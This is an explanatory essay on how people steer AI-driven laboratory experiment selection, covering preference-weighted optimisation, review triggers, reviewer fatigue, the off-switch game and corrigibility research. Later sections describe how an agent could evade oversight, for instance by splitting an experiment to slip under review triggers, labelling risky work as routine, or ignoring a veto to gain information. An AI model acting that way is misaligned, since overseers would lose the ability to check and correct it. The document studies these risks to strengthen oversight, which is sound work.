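If *g* is 2 units higher for one recipe, the expert should prefer it 88 per cent of the time. A neural network learns *g* from the expert's answers. To avoid tiring the expert, the program chooses its questions with BALD, the information score described earlier. The surrogate for the real experiments then uses what the network has learned, and the expert's answers count for less as results arrive. With a simulated expert who was right 80 per cent of the time, the search ranged from no faster to 25 times as fast, depending on the problem.

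CoExBO, the system that battery researchers used to choose between pairs of electrolytes, also learns from comparisons. Each pair includes the experiment an ordinary optimiser would choose, so the user can always pick that one. The system chooses the other using a score that combines the surrogate's prediction with the preferences it has learned.

Adachi and colleagues limit the influence of bad advice by combining the two sources according to their uncertainty. If *s*² is the surrogate's variance at some setting and *v* is the variance of the learned preference on the same scale, the weight on the preference is

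*s*² / (*s*² + *v* + *γt*²*s*²)

where *t* is the number of the experiment and *γ* sets how quickly the preference fades. Inconsistent answers raise *v*, so they count for less. The table uses the paper's value for *γ*, 0.01.

| Experiment | Weight if the preference is certain | Weight if it is as uncertain as the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 20 | 20% | 17% |
| 40 | 6% | 6% |

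Measurements also correct the advice directly. If the preference and the surrogate start out equally uncertain, each has a weight of 50 per cent. If a measurement then cuts the surrogate's variance at one setting to a hundredth of its starting value, the weight on the preference there falls to about 1 per cent.

Adachi and colleagues call this a "no-harm guarantee", but it applies only in the long run, and they acknowledge that advice can slow the search in the short term. They tested the system with simulated users, including some whose choices were systematically reversed. For those users, its results were within the margin of error of the ordinary optimiser's. That is reassuring for a campaign of 100 experiments, but less so for one of 20. The method also needs a fair amount of the expert's time, since the tests used 100 comparisons before the search started.

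Later systems have adapted these ideas. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) still lets the influence of users' preferences fade over time, but adds knowledge from earlier experiments and simulations and lets users switch the preferences off. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (2024) collects comparisons in a separate process, so an expert can answer when convenient while the experiments continue. It adds the learned preference to the prediction, weighted by how much to trust the expert. Nothing in this formula fades with time, so late advice can count as much as early advice, and persistent bad advice can keep harming the search.

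### An advisor that suggests changing strategy

People can also replace the program that chooses the experiments. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built an "AI advisor" to help them decide when to do so. It monitors a self-driving laboratory, compares selection algorithms on the data collected so far and shows researchers the trends. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports its use in a campaign on polymers that conduct both ions and electrons, which could be useful in wearable electronics. The laboratory, Polybot, deposited each polymer film, built transistors from it and measured how well they moved and stored charge.

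Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* describes two ways the researchers intervened during the campaign. When improvements tailed off, the AI adviser suggested a different selection algorithm, and the researchers adopted it, which changed how candidates were scored. The adviser also found that deposition speed had contributed most to the improvement, so the researchers widened the range of speeds, adding candidates that no scoring rule could have picked before.

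Polybot finished after 64 experiments, out of 4,320 possible combinations of conditions. The best material performed 150 per cent better than material made by spin-coating, an established way of making thin films. That gain reflects both the new deposition process and the choice of experiments. Argonne National Laboratory reports that performance improved significantly after the change of algorithm, but the old algorithm might have found some or all of that improvement anyway.

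The advisor gives people information but doesn't learn from their responses. Henry Chan, one of the researchers, calls the interaction "mostly one-way" in Dailing's *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*. The team hopes later versions will learn from what people do. For now, a researcher who keeps rejecting the same kind of suggestion has to change a setting to stop it.

### Rating measurements instead of recipes

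Sometimes the problem lies in the script that turns a measurement into a score. A script might record only the tallest peak in a spectrum. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) shows two light-emitting materials whose spectra differ in shape: one is lopsided and the other has a second peak. Such a script gives them nearly the same value, 415 and 418 nanometres, so an optimiser given only these numbers would treat the materials as almost identical.

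Their remedy is a second Gaussian process that learns from people's ratings of the raw data:

1. After every nine experiments, an expert looks at the new spectra and rates each from 1 to 10.
2. The second model predicts the rating at every untried setting.
3. The program removes settings with a low predicted rating, and the first model chooses among the rest.

In a simulation with one setting, *x*, the researchers distorted the spectra wherever *x* was between 0.3 and 0.6. After 50 experiments, the second model placed the distorted region between 0.3 and 0.59, and the program had learned to avoid it.

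A harder test used data from pulsed laser deposition, in which a laser vaporises a target and the vapour settles as a thin film. An earlier campaign had varied the pressure, the temperature and two laser energies, and had made many poor films. The team simulated the process with the surrogate model from that campaign and took ratings from an expert's ranking of 108 spectra. They compared three methods of mapping how film quality depends on the settings, over 200 simulated experiments. With human ratings, the error fell quickly in the first 50 experiments. Random sampling did worse, and a standard program that always measured where its predictions were most uncertain barely improved.

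The standard program failed partly because it kept sampling at the edges of the range, a known weakness of its selection rule. Random sampling also beat the program, so it is the fairer baseline for human ratings, which outperformed both. But the test doesn't show how the method would perform on a live instrument, which may respond differently from the old surrogate used in the test.

Closing off a region can also make the program miss a discovery. Like an outlier, a spectrum that fits the script badly may be a failure or a discovery, and a low rating steers the program away in either case. It would be safer to rate the quality of the measurement separately from how well it fits the script, and to change the script when a sound measurement doesn't fit.

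Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, use a person's votes instead of a predefined score. As a microscope scans a material, the person compares each new spectrum with the best so far and with a few others chosen at random. The software turns these votes into scores for an ordinary optimiser to maximise. To save the person's time, it then begins to generate votes automatically, using the score of the earlier spectrum most similar to the new one. The person occasionally reviews these automatic votes and reverses any that are wrong.

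The team compared voting entirely by people with voting shared between people and software, using simulated data and measurements of a lead titanate film. They report that the software voted accurately on patterns it had already learned, while people helped it recognise new ones. This follows from the design, because a new kind of spectrum gets the score of its closest familiar match until someone corrects it. Such spectra can appear at any point in a campaign, and Biswas and colleagues criticise their own earlier tools for allowing human input only near the start.

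### Editing the model by hand

The most direct way to redirect the search is to edit part of the model. Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, looked for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons with three carbon atoms, such as propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these scientists edited the classifier that predicted which catalysts would work.

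This kind of classifier has a curve, called a shape function, for each property of a catalyst, and it adds up the values on the curves to make a prediction. Suppose the curve for one property adds 0.8 to the score over a range where the laboratory has tested only two catalysts, and both happened to do well. A chemist who knows of no reason for the effect can set that part of the curve to zero, which lowers the score of every candidate in the range by 0.8. The scientists made edits like this using their knowledge of the molecules that form on a catalyst's surface.

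Huerta and colleagues report that the team found a record-performing catalyst for propylene in five weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work. The equipment could test 30 catalysts in two hours, which may explain much of the difference. Measuring what the editing contributed would require running the same robots with an unedited classifier.

A person can easily inspect an edited curve and calculate its effect on every candidate. But if the software refits the curve to the next batch of results, it may undo the edit without any notice. The person therefore needs to know whether an edit is permanent or only a starting point for further learning.

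### Too little influence and too much

Protection against bad advice can also weaken or block good advice that arrives late. Suppose a technician discovers at experiment 40 that one group of recipes is much more promising than anyone had thought. In CoExBO, the new preference would get a weight of at most 6 per cent, because the weight fades with the age of the campaign, not of the advice. If the technician replaced the belief in πBO at that point, with *β* at 5, a four-to-one preference would change the relative scores by a factor of only 1.2. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that ColaBO, another system for combining expert preferences with optimisation, takes a preference only at the start.

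Developers could restart the count whenever someone gives new advice. The new advice would then have its full effect, but a person who kept repeating the same mistaken advice would remove the protection the count provides. One compromise is to restart the count only when the person records what new information prompted the change.

Software that learns from comparisons can also treat a change of mind as noise. If a chemist has preferred recipe P to recipe Q 20 times, then learns that P is contaminated and votes for Q, a model that simply fits all 21 votes would still predict a 95 per cent chance that the chemist prefers P. The chemist needs a way to withdraw the old votes, because one new vote barely changes the prediction.

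People can also misuse their influence. In the running example, *h*1 starts with a probability of 80 per cent, and a single negative result on test A would make *h*2 more likely than *h*1. If an enthusiastic scientist raises the starting probability to 99 per cent, that would take three negative results in a row. The expected information gain of test A also falls from 0.36 to 0.02 bits, so the agent may decide that the test isn't worth running, in which case *h*1 remains the favourite because nobody tests it.

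Hvarfner and colleagues warn of a similar effect when a user sets *β* too high for the length of the campaign. The search stays near the region the user favoured and finds improvements there, which seem to confirm that the region was a good choice. A laboratory can reduce this risk by letting the agent choose some experiments without the user's advice. It can also recalculate the conclusions using the original prior, to see how much they depend on the user's opinion.

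### Testing steerability

Most of these studies measure whether human input helps the search succeed. A test of steerability has to measure whether the agent's choices change as the person intended, because an agent that quietly ignored a mistaken expert could get excellent results while being impossible to steer.

One way to test whether an instruction changes an agent's choices is to pause a campaign, copy its data and settings, and give the instruction to only one copy. The laboratory can then compare what the two copies propose next without running any experiments. To see whether the effect lasts, it has to let both copies continue, preferably in a simulator or on stored results. Many agents choose partly at random, so the laboratory would need to repeat the comparison and include pairs in which neither copy gets the instruction.

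Suppose the instruction is to prefer recipes without a scarce solvent. The results might look like this:

| Experiments after the instruction | Solvent-free choices without the instruction | Solvent-free choices with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| 6 to 20 | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 21 to 40 | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

Whether this agent passes the test depends on what the person meant. If they had a hunch about which recipes work best, it would be reasonable for the effect of their input to fade, and πBO is designed to make it fade. The fading would be a failure if the laboratory was running out of the solvent. People therefore need to say before the test how large the effect should be and how long it should last, and the software needs separate ways to enter a hunch and a standing rule.

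The test should also cover events that might erase an instruction, such as refitting the surrogate or restarting the software. A language-model agent may lose an instruction when the software shortens a long conversation to make room for new results. Rewording the instruction would show whether the agent responds to its meaning or to particular words. The test could also check for side effects, since an agent told to avoid one solvent should not stop varying the temperature.

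Some test instructions should be unwise but safe, such as a request to return to a region with poor results. A steerable agent would follow the request and report what it expects to lose. The laboratory should score compliance separately from the quality of the results, because a combined score could reward the agent for overruling people whenever it expected to do better.

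## When the agent should stop and ask

People can redirect an agent only if they look at what it proposes, and a fast laboratory can produce more proposals than its staff can read. If an agent proposes 500 experiments a day and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 25 hours, more than three people's full working days. The table compares this with three arrangements that require less review, assuming that the 500 experiments belong to ten campaigns of 50. The review times are illustrative.

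| People review | Decisions a day | Time for each | Total | What nobody reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every experiment | 500 | 3 minutes | 25 hours | Nothing |
| Each campaign, once | 10 | 30 minutes | 5 hours | Choices within the approved limits |
| Fixed checkpoints, every 25 experiments | 20 | 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | Choices between checkpoints |
| Experiments that set off a trigger (5 per cent) | 25 | 3 minutes | 1.3 hours | Anything the triggers miss |

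In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the Toronto team used campaign approval, which suits work where the reviewer can see every option in advance. Scheduled checkpoints let people respond to results, but they occur even when there is nothing to decide. Triggers take the least time if they pick out the right experiments.

### A rule for asking

Asking is worthwhile when

*chance of a veto* × *loss the veto prevents* > *cost of asking*

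Suppose a bad experiment would waste $5,000, and a review costs $30 in staff time and idle equipment. The agent should ask if the chance that the reviewer would veto the experiment is above 0.6 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent, asking prevents an average loss of $100. But if the agent wrongly estimates the chance at 0.2 per cent, it calculates a benefit of only $10 and goes ahead without asking.

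*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of confidence. An agent should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error), which is 99.4 per cent here. The paper also proves that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected cost.

They then tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals. Each model made a prediction, was told how accurate it was likely to be, and chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask when the likely accuracy reached about 53 per cent, and GPT-5-nano at about 91 per cent. The models hadn't been told how harmful an error would be, so these thresholds came from the models themselves. A laboratory that switched models could therefore get a very different number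 of questions without changing any of its rules.

Training corrected the model's threshold for asking more easily than its confidence estimates. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to compare the costs explicitly, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task it hadn't been trained on. When they removed the information about accuracy, the model made up the missing figures and was right only about 84 per cent of the time. Ordinary code can do the comparison, so the hard part is getting a good probability.

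An agent may also need to ask when it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five gaps in each software or database task and scores agents on whether they ask about those gaps without asking needless questions. Reinforcement learning on that score improved both the agents' questions and the share of tasks they completed.

An agent following the rule considers each experiment separately, so it can request more reviews than people have time for. If each of the 500 experiments had a 2 per cent chance of a veto, the agent would request a review of every one. A laboratory with five hours of review time could review only 100, and should pick those with the largest expected loss.

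### Errors the agent is sure about

An agent that stops to ask only when it is uncertain will not ask when it is confidently wrong. If it does not know that a reagent has degraded, for example, it will be as confident as if the reagent were fresh.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate the chance that agents built on them had succeeded or would succeed at each of 100 programming tasks. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22 per cent of the time, but the model's estimates after reviewing the finished work averaged 77 per cent. Across all the models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed tasks were 70 per cent or higher. If a laboratory's agent were equally overconfident, a rule to ask whenever confidence fell below 70 per cent would miss about six of every ten faulty experiments. The study tested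 models from late 2025 on software tasks, so the figure for a current laboratory agent could be quite different.

Asking another model for a second opinion may not help much. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models in the study agreed before the work began on whether an agent would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs worked better, though 45 per cent of failed tasks still got a confident estimate, down from 72 per cent.

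A laboratory therefore needs triggers that do not use the agent's confidence.

| Trigger | The agent must ask when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The settings or materials are unlike anything tried before | A familiar recipe made with a degraded reagent |
| Irreversibility | The experiment would use up a unique sample or do something nobody can undo | Small losses that add up |
| Hazard class | A reagent, organism or condition is on a list that people wrote | Hazards that nobody listed |
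| Random audit | A random draw selects the experiment | Most individual errors |

Software outside the agent should apply these triggers, or the agent could avoid a review by describing an experiment as routine.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) provides theoretical support for the novelty trigger. The agent in the paper may make mistakes it can never recover from, and it asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike its past experience. Its average performance provably approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. This assumption can fail in chemistry if a small change sets off a runaway reaction.

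The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of variables grows. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as many decisions with one variable and 1,024 times as many with four.

Random audits catch few errors directly, but they can show that the agent's probabilities are wrong. Auditing 2 per cent of 500 proposals a day means ten reviews, or half an hour's work. After 30 days, the laboratory would expect six vetoes if the true veto rate were 2 per cent, but fewer than one if it were 0.2 per cent. Three or more vetoes would be good evidence against the lower rate, because the chance of seeing that many is about 94 per cent at the higher rate and 2 per cent at the lower one.

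An agent can also respond differently to different triggers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before some actions, requires active supervision for others and refuses the riskiest. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who can then change the details of an action. A chemist could then lower a dose instead of rejecting the whole experiment.

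### Reviewers who approve too readily

All of these arrangements assume that the reviewer reads the proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through a coding session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it. About 17 per cent blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

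The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a chemist responsible for a laboratory. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But independent evidence is consistent with this result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval did not make clear what the command would do.

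Poor reviewing changes when the agent should ask, because the reviewer may approve an experiment that deserves a veto. If 2 per cent of experiments deserve a veto but the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent of those, each request prevents about $14 of losses on average, less than the $30 it costs. The laboratory would do better to improve its reviews than to have the agent ask more often.

More reviews can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then gets worse. When that number was 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 72 per cent let 22 per cent through. This result assumes that reviewers tire, and Turan did not measure real people. Under the same assumption, someone who reviewed all 500 laboratory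 proposals in a day would catch about 31 per cent of the faulty ones. Reviewing 50 carefully would catch more if the triggers put at least a third of the faulty proposals among those 50.

Reviewers also miss problems because the problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Expert radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during screening than when reading the same cases in a set where cancer was common. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects one proposal in 50 is more likely to miss a bad one than if bad proposals were common.

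*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, moving people between tasks, and not letting anyone review work they would benefit from approving. In a laboratory, the software would have to block an experiment with a planted error even if the reviewer approved it. Planting errors also makes them more common, which might help reviewers notice real ones. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the tendency to miss rare targets has proved hard to reduce.

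People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some rejections may reflect taste, but the difference supports asking people about the design of a campaign instead of each command.

### Seven levels of intervention

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven levels of human intervention in computational research, using the same ten topics for each. Their system takes a machine-learning question through 23 stages, including searching the literature, designing and running experiments, and writing a paper. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance.

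| Level | Where people intervene | Mean score | Valid papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 4.03 | 8 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design, final quality check | 5.03 | 10 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 4.28 | 8 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 5.08 | 6 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six stages in the two rows above | 7.27 | 8 | 7 |
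| Thorough | Eight stages, at the ends of phases | 4.86 | 7 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 5.19 | 10 | 5 |

CoPilot did best, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than full autonomy or constant approval. They report an acceptance rate of 87.5 per cent for CoPilot, but this excludes two topics where it produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot had seven papers accepted and Step-by-Step had five, a small difference for a test of this size.

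Step-by-Step did worse than CoPilot even though it covered all six of CoPilot's stages. Reviewer fatigue cannot explain this, because the interventions were scripted and no live reviewer took part. Liu and colleagues suggest that needless approvals added noise, but chance could also account for some of the gap. The number of interventions is unclear because the paper's table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while its text gives 19 and 29.

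The benchmark uses a language model as judge, and for the one topic the paper describes in detail, the scores come from the system's own quality check. The experiments were also easy to repeat and could not hurt anyone. So the study is better evidence about where advice improves a machine-learning paper than about when a chemistry agent should stop.

CoPilot also used a rule called SmartPause, which pauses the system when its estimated uncertainty at a stage exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and runs without pausing at stages the researcher nearly always approves. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause by itself, so its contribution to CoPilot's score is unknown.

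SmartPause could save a careful reviewer a lot of time, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading would train it to stop pausing. Random audits and planted errors would help show whether a stage's approvals come from reliable work or an inattentive reviewer. SmartPause also starts from the system's own uncertainty, so it can miss errors when the system is confident.

In one Full-Auto run, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on small data sets and reported exactly zero bias for all of them. The software logged a warning that the results were identical, but the run continued and produced a paper whose results could not answer its research question. A simpler trigger, a fixed rule to stop and ask after this kind of warning, would have caught the problem regardless of the system's confidence.

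### The off-switch game

These methods determine when an agent should ask, but an agent that can plan might have reasons to avoid asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are.

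Suppose an experiment has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 units to the person and a 30 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Running it immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case applies and always chooses correctly, they will stop the harmful experiment, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units on average. The agent therefore gains 6 units by waiting, which is the chance of a veto (30 per cent) times the harm it prevents (20 units). This is the asking rule when asking has no downside.

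An agent gains from asking a person when it is uncertain about an experiment's value. If it is certain the experiment is worth 10 units, it gains nothing by waiting for an answer. If it also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the person will wrongly stop the experiment, waiting is worth only 9.5 units, so it expects to do better by acting alone. Overconfidence can therefore make an agent avoid oversight as well as ask too rarely.

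The agent has a reason to defer only if the reviewer judges proposals carefully. In the first example, if the reviewer approves 97 per cent of proposals at random, waiting is worth 0.97 units, slightly less than running the experiment immediately.

The result also depends on the person knowing enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with private information can sometimes serve even a perfectly rational person better by not asking. In one example, an agent has code for deleting files, and only the person knows which operating system the computer runs. Only the agent knows whether its code would do little harm on the wrong system or crash it. Always asking is worth 1 unit on average, but running the less harmful code without asking and asking only about code that could crash the computer is worth 1.75.

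If the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can make every decision without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, and Garber and colleagues find that it can make asking less often the agent's best strategy. Deferring to the person may therefore not be the best choice when the agent's explanation leaves out part of what it knows.

### Why information alone gives no reason to defer

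The knowledge-seeking agent described earlier, which *AIXIjs* (2017) defines formally, is certain about what it should value, even if it is very uncertain about the world. It calculates an experiment's value in bits from its own model, and a person's disapproval does not reduce that value.

In the earlier example, the hazardous test C has an expected information gain of 0.65 bits and the harmless test A has 0.36. Suppose the agent expects people to veto C 30 per cent of the time, and would run A after a veto. Asking then has an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.56 bits, compared with 0.65 for running C without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue more generally that the agent never gains by waiting for a person's choice if that choice provides no information about the value of the action.

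An agent can learn about the world from a veto. A technician might object because a reagent is old, which would change the agent's estimate of what the test could reveal. That gives the agent a reason to listen to the objection, but not to obey it if the agent still expects to learn more by going ahead.

Unlike a program that only ranks experiments, an agent that writes its own plans might act on the incentive to avoid oversight, for instance by splitting one large experiment into several that are each too small to trigger a review.

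One remedy is to have the agent value information only as far as it serves what people want, remain uncertain about what they want, and treat a veto as evidence of it. However, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch argument assumes an agent that already tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which nobody knows how to ensure. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts corrections.

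Another remedy is to rank the objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, an agent that maximises a single reward cannot meet all five standard requirements for accepting shutdown and correction. The paper instead gives the agent separate safety objectives that take priority over the task. Obeying a veto would then be a hard constraint on a laboratory agent, which would otherwise only be penalised for disobeying. Permissions enforced outside the agent are still necessary, because developers may fail to give the agent the objectives they intended.

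*The Oversight Game* (2025) instead addresses how to use limited human attention, without relying on the agent being uncertain about what people want.

### Who should choose

Some researchers want people to keep choosing the experiments. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describe a workflow in which AI continually reviews hypotheses against new results and scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, goes further, arguing that science does not need autonomous research tools at all. He prefers "AI in the loop", where AI checks and strengthens work that people lead, because reviewing a machine's output puts people in a secondary role.

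Hosseini could still reply to the workload calculation that a laboratory should run only as many experiments as its scientists can understand. That limit would be practical for a campaign of 30 experiments or for biological studies that take weeks. A laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments a day would have to give up most of the speed that automation provides.

A second position is that people should set the limits and let agents choose within them. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should frame objectives, set constraints, govern risks and interpret results, while AI handles the execution. He recommends instructing the agent to get human approval for any action not explicitly stated in the protocol. This is a sensible default for a fixed procedure. But if the protocol is only "find the best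 recipe", almost every choice could count as either permitted or unstated, so the limits have to be specific.

The third position is that agents should choose freely when little can go wrong. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for something close to this for AI agents in general, with only higher-impact or uncertain actions going to human reviewers. The asking rule supports this for cheap, harmless experiments. If a bad experiment would waste $500 instead of $5,000, a 2 per cent chance of a veto makes a review worth only $10, less than the $30 it costs.

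A low-hazard experiment can still cause a large loss. A harmless measurement can use up the last of a rare sample, and a simulation that takes little compute can produce a false result that misdirects a year of work. People therefore need to decide which experiments an agent may choose freely, based on everything the laboratory could lose, and the agent should not be able to change those decisions.
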